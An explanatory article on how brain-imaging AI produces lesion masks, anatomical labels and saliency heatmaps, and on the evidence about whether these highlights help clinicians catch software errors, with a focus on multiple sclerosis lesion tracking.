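# Highlighted Regions in Brain-Imaging AI: How They Are Made and Whether They Help Clinicians Catch Errors

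## What a highlighted region on a brain scan is

Many AI programs that analyse brain scans draw their results on the image. A coloured patch covers a suspected lesion (an area of damaged tissue), or an outline traces a structure such as the hippocampus, and a clinician can compare the mark with the scan underneath. The main argument for showing the mark, rather than only a verdict, is that the clinician can then catch the software's mistakes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers one large group, computer-assisted detection software, which directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality.

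In multiple sclerosis, inflammation strips the insulating sheath from nerve fibres and leaves lesions in the brain. Suppose a radiologist is comparing a patient's yearly scan with the previous one. The patient already has more than twenty lesions, and the software has coloured most of them blue, for stable. One small patch is red, for new. If it is a real new lesion, the disease is active, and the neurologist may move the patient to a stronger drug. Mastilović, Heinzlef and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of two AI techniques for the detection of new T2/FLAIR lesions*, tested a program with this colour scheme, Pixyl.Neuro.MS, on 35 patients. In one example they print, the software marked an artefact, a false signal at the border between the brain and the fluid around it, as a new lesion.

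### The scan underneath

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to draw a signal from the hydrogen in the body's water. A computer turns the signal into a three-dimensional grid of small boxes called voxels, each holding one number for brightness. The radiologist looks at slices of this grid in shades of grey, while the software works on the numbers. Wiltgen, McGinnis and colleagues (2024), in *LST-AI*, describe a research program that marks multiple sclerosis lesions. Its grid has 192 voxels along each side, about seven million in all, and each voxel is a 1 mm cube. Mastilović and colleagues counted new lesions that were at least 3 mm across, and a cube of that width holds 27 of these voxels.

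Changing the timing of the pulses produces image types that show the same tissue differently, and two of them matter here. On a T1-weighted image, fluid is dark, the white matter (the brain's wiring) is light and the cortex (its outer layer) is grey, according to Case Western Reserve University's teaching page *Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) of the Brain and Spine*. This makes the anatomy easy to follow, and Rocca, Preziosa and colleagues (2024), in *Current and future role of MRI in the diagnosis and prognosis*, call three-dimensional T1 images crucial for measuring brain volume and shrinkage. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) suppresses the signal from fluid and leaves inflamed or damaged tissue bright. Many multiple sclerosis lesions lie right against the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers inside the brain. These lesions can be hard to see on the older T2-weighted image,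 where the fluid is also bright, but they stand out on FLAIR because the fluid is black.

### From scan to mask

Segmentation assigns each voxel in a scan to a structure, a lesion, or neither. The voxels assigned to one structure or lesion form its mask, and the coloured patch on the screen is that mask displayed over the scan.

The usual tool is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that developers tune on labelled examples. Wiltgen and colleagues trained LST-AI on 491 pairs of T1 and FLAIR images, all from one model of scanner. An older program drafted the lesion outlines, one of four neuroradiologists corrected each draft, and a senior colleague reviewed them all. During training, the network produces its own mask for an example, a formula measures how much it differs from the experts' mask, and the training procedure changes the adjustable numbers to reduce the difference.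 Part of LST-AI's formula penalizes missing lesion tissue more heavily than marking healthy tissue, so a preference between the two errors is built into the tool before anyone runs it on a patient.

For a new patient, the program aligns the scan to a standard template, removes the skull and rescales the brightness. The network then estimates the probability that each voxel belongs to a lesion. LST-AI and many similar tools use a network design called the U-Net, in which an encoder extracts features from the image, a decoder builds them up into a segmentation, and shortcut connections carry detail from the encoder to the decoder (Dao and Ly, 2025, *A Comprehensive Study on Medical Image Segmentation using Deep Neural Networks*). LST-AI runs three U-Nets and averages their output. In one slice that Wiltgen and colleagues show, two of the networks each produced a false mark and the third missed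 a lesion that the other two had found, but the average was right in all three places.

The term "probability" slightly overstates what the score measures. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, explains that the score shows how strongly a model favours an answer and does not directly measure how reliable the answer is, so a wrong answer can have a high score.

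A mask marks each voxel as either in or out, so the program applies a threshold and includes only the voxels with values above it. The default threshold is 0.5 in *LST-AI*, a research-only program from the Technical University of Munich. Users can change it with one setting in the August 2026 pre-release.

Last, the program groups marked voxels that touch each other into connected regions and treats each region as one lesion. Whether voxels must share a face to count as touching, or just a corner, is set by convention, as is the smallest region worth counting. *MIRTO* (2026), a test of models that look for anomalies in brain MRI, found that changing the definition of a lesion altered the measured share of lesions found about elevenfold, purely because the number of lesions to find had changed. The scanner can also affect the count. According to *Clinical 7 Tesla magnetic resonance imaging*,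 some lesions that look merged on a common 3-tesla scanner turn out to be several small ones on a stronger 7-tesla scanner.

### What the threshold changes

The grid below is an invented example of one slice, showing the probability that a network might give each of its 35 voxels. Bold numbers mark the voxels that experts would outline: a lesion of six voxels on the left and a faint one of two voxels on the right. An artefact causes the two values of 0.6 in row E.

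| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | **0.6** | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.1 | **0.8** | **0.9** | 0.4 | 0.1 | **0.4** | 0.1 |
| C | 0.0 | **0.4** | **0.6** | 0.1 | 0.0 | **0.4** | 0.1 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

If the program marks every voxel at or above the threshold, three settings give three different pictures:

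| Threshold | Six-voxel lesion | Faint lesion | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | marked, plus two healthy voxels | marked | marked |
| 0.5 | five of six voxels marked | missed | marked |
| 0.7 | three of six voxels marked | missed | unmarked |

No threshold marks both lesions without also marking the artefact, because the artefact has higher values than the faint lesion. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 marks both lesions, but it keeps the false mark and enlarges the outline of the larger lesion. Raising it to 0.7 removes the false mark, but still misses the faint lesion and leaves half of the larger one unmarked.

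Developers often add a size filter, which deletes any region with fewer than a set number of voxels. At 0.3, a minimum of three voxels would delete both the artefact and the faint lesion. *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) used size filters to reduce false marks in a competition but advised against them in the clinic, where experts can better judge whether a small region matters.

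On real scans, too, small lesions are missed more often than large ones. At one fixed threshold, the main group of models in *MIRTO* found between 91.5% and 99.7% of large lesions but at most 12 of 165 small ones. Those models learn without expert outlines, which puts them at a disadvantage. Wiltgen and colleagues report that their network, which learned from outlines, found more than 75% of lesions between 10 and 100 cubic millimetres. Better processing of a network's output can somewhat reduce the trade-off between missed lesions and false marks. *Adaptive Post-Processing Drives Instance-Level Detection in Stroke Lesion Segmentation* (2026) combined a lower threshold with a filter for spurious regions. In one patient this cut the error in the lesion count from 14 to 2. Across all patients the gain was modest, about 0.03 on a 0-to-1 score that combines missed lesions and false marks, and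 the average error in lesion volume grew by 0.07 ml.

Researchers choose the threshold in different ways. *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025) tried many pairs of threshold and minimum size and kept the pair whose masks best overlapped the experts' masks. Overlap is a sensible technical target, but it doesn't account for whether a missed lesion is worse for the patient than a false mark. *Scanner-specific optimisation of automated lesion segmentation in MS* compared the default threshold of 0.5 with thresholds adjusted to each scanner, and based the adjustment on a single participant, the one with the median lesion volume.

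### Forms of highlight, and how each can be wrong

A mask covers the voxels that the software assigns to a lesion or structure. A region label gives a marked area its anatomical name, such as "left hippocampus". A bounding box is a rectangle around a suspected finding, rather than a tracing of its outline. A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the image according to an estimate of how much each part influenced the AI's output.

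Two overlays that look alike can mean different things. In companion guidance on detection software, the FDA includes programs that mark possible liver lesions but excludes programs that only segment the liver. Similarly, a patch over the hippocampus on a brain scan may only show where the hippocampus is.

The artefact in the opening case caused a false mark, which is a region that the AI highlights where the finding is absent. Mastilović and colleagues counted 61 false marks from the software alone. Artefacts caused 24 of them, and most of the others came from poor alignment of the two scans or from slowly growing old lesions. A missed lesion is a real lesion that the AI doesn't highlight.

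A mark can also be on a real lesion but have the wrong outline, as at 0.3 and 0.7 in the grid. This matters most when the decision depends on a volume or on growth since the last scan. Even when the outline is good, the label can be wrong, which matters in multiple sclerosis because the location of lesions counts towards the diagnosis. LST-AI labels lesions by checking for contact with brain regions in a fixed order, starting with the ventricles. It therefore labels a large lesion that reaches both the ventricles and the cortex only as "periventricular" (beside the ventricles).

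The remaining error is a right answer for the wrong reason. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites chest X-ray models that detected a collapsed lung by the drain inserted to treat it. Such a model scores well in testing but fails on patients who have no drain yet, and they are the ones who need the diagnosis. A heatmap might expose the shortcut if it shows what the model used, not merely what seems plausible to a clinician.

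### Counting the errors

To count errors, investigators need a reference standard, which is the set of answers they treat as correct when scoring the AI and the readers. It can come from expert consensus or from examining tissue after surgery, for example. Mastilović and colleagues had two readers compare the old and new scans side by side and agree on the new lesions, after a discussion that included the software's marks. If both readers and the software missed a lesion, it would be absent from this standard, and the miss would not be counted as an error.

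By that standard 9 of the 35 patients had new lesions. The published percentages imply the following counts for Pixyl.Neuro.MS working alone:

| | New lesion present | No new lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks a new lesion | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Software marks none | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 9 | 26 | 35 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with new lesions that the software marks, here 9 of 9, or 100%. Specificity is the share of cases without new lesions that it leaves unmarked, here 7 of 26, or 27%. Positive predictive value is the share of marked cases that have new lesions, here 9 of 28, or 32% (the paper prints 31.2%, but the counts give 32.1%). This last figure is the relevant one for a radiologist looking at a red patch. It means that about two in three patients with a red patch had no new lesion.

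The perfect sensitivity is based on only nine patients, and its 95% confidence interval extends down to about 66%. Positive predictive value also depends on how common new lesions are among a clinic's patients. If only 10 patients in 100 had them, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag those 10 and about 66 others, and the positive predictive value would drop to 13%.

The results also depend on whether patients or lesions are counted. In a patient-level count, the software can score a correct detection for a patient with a new lesion even if the red patch lies elsewhere in the brain. Counting each lesion separately prevents this error. Wiltgen and colleagues did so on 103 test scans and found an average sensitivity of 0.70 and an average positive predictive value of 0.64, so the program missed roughly three in ten lesions and about a third of its marks were false. Specificity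 has no good equivalent at the lesion level because there is no natural number of absent lesions to divide by.

All these figures describe software working alone, but in a hospital a clinician accepts or rejects each mark. A reader study tests the clinician and software together by having clinicians interpret the same cases under different conditions, such as with and without AI. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions that reuse the same cases, so that readers don't rely on memory in the second session. When the two readers in the study by Mastilović and colleagues used Pixyl.Neuro.MS, they rejected nearly all the false marks. Among the 26 patients without new lesions, one reader wrongly reported a new lesion in one patient, and the other reader made no such errors. This is encouraging, but the same two people also set the reference standard, so a false mark that they both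 accepted would probably not have been counted as an error.

A convincing highlight is dangerous because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that a visually persuasive explanation may strengthen this bias, so a highlight meant to help clinicians catch errors could lead them to check less. A false highlight is at least visible on the tissue it misdescribes, but a missed lesion has no highlight to inspect, and a model that relies on a shortcut may still highlight exactly the right place.

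## Choosing what to highlight: lesion masks, labelled anatomy or heatmaps

A lesion mask shows which tissue the software has classified as lesion, but not why. A radiologist can often still judge whether the mask is right by switching it off and looking at the tissue underneath.

Labelled anatomy is one step further from a diagnosis. After software measures the left hippocampus, for example, a person or another program must compare its volume with the volumes found in healthy people of the same age and draw a conclusion. The clinician can check the outline against the scan and the volume against the reference range, but the conclusion may still be wrong because a small hippocampus has several possible causes.

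A heatmap usually accompanies a classifier, a network that gives one answer for a whole image, such as a type of tumour or, in dementia research, "Alzheimer's disease". The heatmap is meant to show which parts of the image the network used, but the scan alone can't confirm this. If the colour lies over a tumour, the radiologist can see that the tumour is there but not that the network used it. Checking this requires experiments on the network, which a radiologist can't run from a hospital workstation.

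### How a heatmap is computed

Many heatmap methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if one input changed slightly. Calculating the gradient for every pixel produces the simplest heatmap, but it is rather noisy.

Grad-CAM, probably the most familiar method in medical imaging, looks inside the network instead. A network of the usual image-reading type turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that each record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM adds these maps together, giving more weight to those that raise the score for the diagnosis in question. In slightly simplified notation, the formula that Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, give is:

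heatmap = ReLU(α₁F₁ + α₂F₂ + … + αₙFₙ)

Each F is a feature map, and each α is the gradient of the diagnosis's score with respect to that map, averaged over all positions in it. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Suppose there are two maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their values are 2 and 1, the heatmap shows 0.8. Where their values are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, so the heatmap shows nothing even though that place counted against the diagnosis. A blank area on a Grad-CAM overlay may therefore have had a large effect on the score.

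The heatmap is also coarse. Akter and colleagues used images 384 pixels wide and a standard network, ResNet-50, whose last stage shrinks them to a 12 by 12 grid. The software stretches this grid over the image, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. The coloured blob's smooth edge comes from this stretching and shouldn't be read as the edge of anything in the brain.

Integrated gradients scores each pixel by comparing the image with a baseline that stands for the absence of information, often a black image. The program fades the real image in from the baseline in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. The fading helps because once a network is nearly certain, a small change to even a decisive pixel hardly moves the output, so the gradient at the finished image understates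 that pixel's role. Because of the multiplication, however, a pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, the dark fluid on a FLAIR image therefore receives almost no colour, however much the network relied on it.

A third approach, occlusion, covers one small part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. It is easy to understand but slow, because the network must run again for every patch.

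### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap is faithful if it reflects what the network used, and plausible if it looks sensible to a clinician. A plausible heatmap for pneumonia, for example, covers the parts of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing AI explanations, measures plausibility as agreement with regions that people have marked, which doesn't show whether the network used those regions.

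For the chest X-ray models that recognised a collapsed lung by its drain, a faithful heatmap would centre on the drain, even though that would look wrong. A heatmap spread over the collapsed lung would look right but hide the models' reliance on the drain.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested the faithfulness of heatmaps in two ways. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A heatmap that stays the same despite these changes can't be showing what the network learned.

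Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that has no training. The result for integrated gradients was mixed. After several layers were randomised, the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map, but the bird from one test photograph was still visible in the heatmap, so someone judging by eye would probably have accepted it.

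*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of the 2018 tests depend on the task and the images. Guided backpropagation also passed when the tasks were designed so that each picture contained several objects and only one was relevant. A method that failed in 2018 therefore isn't necessarily unreliable on every task. Passing is weak evidence that a method is reliable, because it shows only that the heatmap depends on the network in some way.

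The other early landmark, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew a second set to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM did best overall among the methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's, and its hottest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often, in relative terms. Harvard Medical School announced the journal version in October 2022 in *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

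The averages combine very different results for individual findings. Grad-CAM overlapped the reference better than the radiologists did for two findings, but its overlap was 76.2% worse than theirs for lung lesions. The gap was widest for findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. Multiple sclerosis lesions often have all three features, so the result is discouraging for brain imaging even though it comes from chest imaging.

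The benchmark measured the heatmaps' plausibility, so it can't show whether they were unfaithful to the network. If the colour misses the lesion, either the heatmap misrepresents what the network used or the network relied on another part of the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell which.

### Testing faithfulness, and why the tests disagree

Researchers usually test a heatmap's faithfulness by altering the image. In a deletion test, the program removes the hottest regions first and records how quickly the network loses confidence. In an insertion test, it starts from an empty image and restores the hottest regions first. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

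The result of a deletion test depends heavily on how patches are removed from the image. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests on a breast MRI classifier, scoring each by the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. When they painted patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order of removal scored 0.355, so the heatmap looked barely better than random. When they made the network ignore the patches altogether, Grad-CAM did clearly better, scoring 0.336 against 0.512 for random order. This is probably because the network had never seen a scan with solid black squares, so its confidence collapsed whichever patches were painted. The classifier was right in only 57% of test cases, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to more accurate classifiers.

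*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports an even odder result on chest X-rays. On one test of this kind, where higher is better, a random mask scored 0.683 and Grad-CAM scored 0.594. Yet Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused than those of methods that scored higher. Either Grad-CAM's maps were unfaithful or the test was poor, and the authors advise caution with the test.

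Akter and colleagues compared the two properties on brain MRI, using 3,064 images from 233 patients and covering three types of tumour. They trained one network normally and another with an added penalty whenever flipping or cropping an image changed its heatmap in a way that didn't match the flip or crop. The penalty didn't use tumour outlines, but the heatmaps still moved towards the tumours.

| Measure | Normal training | With the penalty |
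|---|---|---|
| Hottest point lies in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of total heat in the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion test (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion test (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps' location improved on both measures, but their faithfulness improved on one test, worsened on another and stayed the same on the third. The study used one dataset and one random starting point, and the faithfulness scores differed only slightly, so the heatmaps may still have become more faithful. Even so, the results show that a vendor's chart of heat landing on tumours is not evidence of faithfulness.

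The most striking figures are for pituitary tumours, which both networks named correctly more than 94% of the time, even though the heatmap's hottest point fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of images. Earlier research found that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted without looking at the tumour, from cues such as which slice of the head the image shows. The heatmaps may have accurately shown that the networks were using the wrong evidence.

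### Trimming the heatmap to fit the lesion

If a heatmap highlights areas outside the lesion, an obvious remedy is to remove that highlighting. *SegX* (Zhang, Zhu and Luo, 2025) does this by using a separate segmentation network to produce a mask of the clinically relevant area. It then multiplies the heatmap by the mask, which sets values outside that area to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

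They tested it on skin photographs and chest X-rays, and it slightly raised the overlap with the correct region in every comparison. For one network with Grad-CAM, overlap rose from 0.084 to 0.093 on skin images and from 0.033 to 0.035 on X-rays, where 1 is a perfect match. A good mask almost guarantees some rise, because the program has deleted the parts that didn't match.

Trimming makes the heatmap more plausible but not more faithful, because the classifier still relies on the same pixels. In the collapsed-lung case, trimming would erase the drain from the picture and leave whatever faint colour happened to lie on the lung. Zhang and colleagues warn that hiding the background may lead clinicians to overestimate a model's reliability.

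Their answer is a companion score, SegU, which measures how well the untrimmed heatmap overlaps the mask. A low score suggests that the classifier relied on the wrong part of the image. This seems to me the better half of the proposal, because it uses the mismatch as a warning. With Grad-CAM on skin images, the average score was 0.112 when one classifier was right and 0.015 when it was wrong. With SHAP, another way of computing heatmaps, the averages were 0.133 and 0.122, too close to be much use. These are group averages, and no clinician took part, so we don't know how many individual errors the score would catch.

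### Diagnosing from a map of the tissue

A different design segments the scan first and bases the diagnosis on the result. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known example, a system for retinal scans from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One network turns the three-dimensional scan into a tissue map, in which every voxel has a label such as a retinal layer, a pocket of fluid or an artefact. A second network receives only this map and recommends how urgently the patient should see a specialist.

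Unlike a heatmap added afterwards, which may not show what the network used, the map contains everything the second network had to work with. An ophthalmologist who finds fluid labelled where the scan shows none has therefore found an error in what the recommendation was based on.

Splitting the system into two networks also makes it easier to fix. The system got 46.6% of referrals wrong on scans from a different make of scanner. The researchers retrained only the first network, using outlined scans from the new machine, and the error rate fell to 3.4%. The second network needed no change because a tissue map looks much the same whichever scanner is used.

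The second network, which turns the map into advice, is as opaque as any other. It can receive a perfect map and still give the wrong advice, and nothing in the map explains why. A specialist who trusts the map can partly guard against this by reaching an independent conclusion from it and noticing any disagreement, and the engineers at least know which half of the system to examine. In brain imaging, developers can sometimes do better by replacing the second network with arithmetic. If the final step compares the volume of the hippocampus with a published range for the patient's age, anyone can repeat it.

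This design requires experts to outline many tissues by hand before the first network can learn them. The second network also cannot detect a sign of disease that has no label on the map, though a classifier that reads the raw scan might.

### Explaining the mask itself

A network that draws lesion masks can use tissue outside the mask to decide what goes inside it, so the mask doesn't fully explain the network's decision. Explanation methods made for classifiers don't transfer easily to these networks. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024) point out in *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation* that Grad-CAM has to be applied to one layer of the network, and a U-Net has no obvious candidate. The narrow middle layer summarises the image, but shortcut connections carry information around it. The last layer makes the decision but holds no such summary.

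Their own method finds the smallest part of an image that is enough to reproduce the mask. It starts by blacking out everything except the marked object. If the network no longer draws nearly the same mask, the program widens the visible area a little and tries again. Once the network reproduces the mask, the program removes any visible parts that aren't needed. They tested the method on artificial triangles, everyday photographs and scans of abdominal organs.

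In *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on brain lesions. Their data came from 687 patients and 4,043 scans (4,023 according to the methods section). They took 178 lesions of average size, blacked out the rest of the brain, and restored the surrounding tissue in rings. The network did not recognise the lesions on their own. It needed about 7 mm of surrounding tissue to find all 178, and its scores kept rising until 12 to 15 mm were visible. So a marked lesion close to a bad artefact deserves a second look, even if the artefact lies outside the marked area.

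The same researchers produced a separate heatmap for each lesion by adding slight noise to the scan 50 times, calculating the gradients for that lesion's voxels each time, and averaging the results. On FLAIR, the values were positive inside a lesion and negative just around it, which means the network responds to a bright spot against darker surroundings. FLAIR also influenced the marks much more than the T1-weighted image did. Both findings are reassuring because radiologists look for the same contrast on the same type of image.

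These heatmaps might also help find errors. The median peak value was 2.00 for real lesions that the network had marked, 1.63 for false marks, 1.20 for missed lesions and 0.47 for healthy areas chosen at random. With several thousand regions, these differences are far too large to be chance. But the groups could still overlap heavily, and the paper doesn't report how many of its 1,818 false marks a cut-off would remove or how many real lesions it would also remove. The program also can't draw a heatmap for a missed lesion without being given its location, so someone must already have noticed the lesion.

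Shapley values instead measure how much each type of image contributed. They come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings fairly among the players. The program tries every combination of image types, measures how much the result improves when a given type is added, and averages those improvements over every order in which the types could be added. Suppose a network's masks score 0.6 with FLAIR alone, 0.3 with T1 alone, 0.7 with both and 0 with neither. FLAIR adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. T1 adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to the full 0.7.

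*Clinical Interpretability of Deep Learning Segmentation Through Shapley-Derived Agreement and Uncertainty Metrics* (December 2025) applied this to four image types in 1,351 brain-tumour cases. It compared the network's ranking of the image types with one from a published protocol and, in about a hundred cases, with a ranking by two medical students. The network's ranking tended to agree with the human ones when its masks were good. The masks tended to be worse in cases where the ranking varied between five trained versions of the same network.

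This is meant to show clinicians when to distrust a mask, but the study calculated the Shapley values from each mask's overlap with an expert's outline. A new patient has no such outline, and having one would make the warning unnecessary. A hospital would have to base the calculation on something else, which the study did not test. As it stands, the method is more useful to developers than to a radiologist assessing a new patient. Another weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that no radiologists took part in the ranking.

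### Adding words to a mark

Even a perfectly faithful highlight can leave a clinician unsure what it is meant to show. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) showed 36 radiologists heatmaps from a lung-cancer classifier on 20 cases and asked them to describe the highlighted areas in their own words. The radiologists marked 41 distinct areas but agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only five (12%).

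That figure is strict because it requires all the radiologists who annotated an area to agree. Average agreement was higher, at 72% for benign cases that the AI had classified correctly and 50% for cancers that it had missed. The areas with almost perfect agreement were normal anatomy, mostly blood vessels. The radiologists also saw only one slice per case, whereas one normally tells a vessel from a nodule by following the structure through neighbouring slices. With full scans, they would surely have agreed more often. Still, the heatmap alone didn't show what the AI had found, and a clinician who mistakes a highlighted vessel for a nodule can't judge the AI's reasoning.

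A region label removes some of this doubt, and software can also write sentences from its masks. It counts the connected regions, adds up their volumes, compares their positions with labelled anatomy and fills in a template. For a patient with multiple sclerosis, the result might read "14 lesions, total volume 6.2 ml, 9 beside the ventricles". In epilepsy, the MELD software adds a report of the measured features behind each mark. A reader can trace every number in such a text back to a coloured patch, but errors in the mask carry over into the text. If the software misses one of 15 lesions, the sentence reports 14 and looks just as complete. A phrase such as "typical of multiple sclerosis" cannot be traced this way, because no mask contains that judgement, and the reader would need to know where it came from.

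The newest systems write the text without drawing masks first. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, November 2026) presents Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain, head and neck examinations and their reports. It answers questions about a whole MRI or CT examination and writes radiology reports. On tests of locating, describing and diagnosing abnormalities, it beat GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, by an average of 15.9 percentage points.

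Neuro-VL gives locations in words, such as "right frontal lobe", but doesn't outline the lesion. The paper's examples include attention maps, which are heatmaps showing which parts of the scan the model weighted while it produced a given piece of text. Before each answer, the model writes out which scans it received and what it found on them. Zhao and colleagues say that neither the attention maps nor the written reasoning has been shown to reflect how the model reaches its answers. An early version described findings on types of scan it hadn't been given, and the team had to change the training to reduce this.

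Words are also less exact than a mask. When the researchers asked Neuro-VL for the size of brain tumours, its estimates differed from measurements based on tumour masks by an average of 7 to 9 mm in each direction. The researchers also used masks to work out the correct answers to some of the questions about location. To make those answers less ambiguous, they left out the smaller half of the lesions in each dataset that had masks, so the scores are less informative about the small lesions that clinicians most easily overlook.

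In 246 examinations with a known tumour or stroke, the researchers named the wrong part of the brain in the question. Neuro-VL still gave the right location 91.5% of the time, compared with 57.7% for GPT-5.4. This shows that the model can answer correctly despite a clinician's error, but whether clinicians can catch the model's errors from its text and attention maps is still untested. Zhao and colleagues are now studying clinicians working with Neuro-VL.

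## Multiple sclerosis: marking new lesions between two scans

New lesions can form in multiple sclerosis without causing symptoms, so neurologists usually order an MRI about once a year to check whether a patient's drug is working. *Silent lesions on MRI imaging* (Min, Spelman and colleagues, 2018) used an international patient registry to study scans that showed new lesions in people with no new symptoms. Doctors changed the drug after 26.9% of scans with one new lesion and 50.2% of scans with six.

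Missing a new lesion can leave a patient on a drug that isn't working, while marking one that isn't there can lead to an unnecessary switch to a stronger drug with its own side effects. Neurologists also disagree about how many new lesions amount to treatment failure. Proposed cut-offs range from one to more than three, according to *Assessing treatment response in multiple sclerosis*.

New lesions are a reliable sign of active inflammation, but they are less useful for predicting a patient's future. *From MRI activity to treatment escalation in relapsing multiple sclerosis* describes an analysis of ten clinical trials that found little robust evidence that lesion measures predict an individual's later relapses or disability. Software that finds more new lesions therefore gives the neurologist a better picture of inflammation, but it may not improve patients' outcomes.

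### Why radiologists miss new lesions

A modern FLAIR scan can have up to 300 slices, and a radiologist has to compare them with last year's. The patient's head is rarely at the same angle twice, so corresponding slices cut through the brain along different planes and show only some of the same tissue. An old lesion can therefore look new because last year's slice missed it. A new lesion is also easy to overlook among twenty old ones.

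*New/Enlarging T2 Lesions in a Progressive Multiple Sclerosis Trial Cohort* compared two ways of finding new or enlarging lesions in 887 pairs of scans. A neuroradiologist reading the original, unaligned images found them in 5.2% of pairs, while a computer-aided method, in which an expert checked the software's marks, found them in 19.7%. A second neuroradiologist then reviewed seven of the disputed pairs with aligned images and found about as many lesions as the computer-aided method had. Knowing the earlier results probably helped this reader, but the review suggests that the lack of alignment explains part of the gap.

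Routine reports miss many lesions too. *A real-world clinical validation for AI-based MRI monitoring in multiple sclerosis* (Barnett, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 397 pairs of scans. An expert consensus found new or enlarging lesions in 60 of them. The published percentages imply that the radiologists' reports identified 35 of the 60 and that the software, iQ-MS, identified 56 on its own. Among the other 337 pairs, the reports wrongly described new activity in about four, and the software wrongly detected it in about eight.

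Sensitivity also depends on the radiologist's training. On scan pairs taken with a consistent scanner setup, routine reports had a sensitivity of 60.4% overall but 76.0% when specialist neuroradiologists wrote them. If a study compares AI-assisted specialists with routine reports, some of the apparent benefit of the software will therefore come from the specialists' skill.

### From two scans to one coloured overlay

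The software first aligns the scans by shifting and rotating one until it fits the other. It may also match their brightness, because a different scanner can make unchanged tissue look brighter. Scanner changes are common. In *A Clinically-Compatible Workflow for Computer-Aided Assessment of Brain Disease Activity* (Combès, Kerbrat and colleagues, 2021), 30 of the 54 patients had their second scan on a different machine.

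Small alignment errors can produce false marks. Suppose an old lesion is a cube 5 mm wide and the alignment is off by 1 mm. A strip of 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 mm³ then sticks out on one side and looks like growth. That is about twice the minimum size that Combès and colleagues set for a new lesion. Shifting and rotating a scan can't correct for brain shrinkage since the last one. Mastilović and colleagues linked some of Pixyl.Neuro.MS's alignment errors to severe shrinkage.

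The next step is segmentation. The simpler design segments each scan separately and compares the two masks, but a lesion whose probability is close to the threshold can then look new when almost nothing has changed. If the threshold is 0.5 and the network gives a faint old lesion a probability of 0.48 one year and 0.52 the next, the lesion will be missing from the first mask and present in the second.

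Combès and colleagues instead gave one network both sets of images so it could learn to recognise the change itself. This requires training examples in which experts have outlined only the new lesions, and such examples are scarce. The team had 152 outlined lesions from 41 patients and set aside 17 of the patients for testing.

The team also set a very low threshold. The program groups voxels with values above 0.01 and keeps any group larger than 12 mm³ that has at least one voxel above 0.1. They accepted extra false marks to miss fewer lesions because they expected readers to reject the false ones, so the safety of the design depends on the readers.

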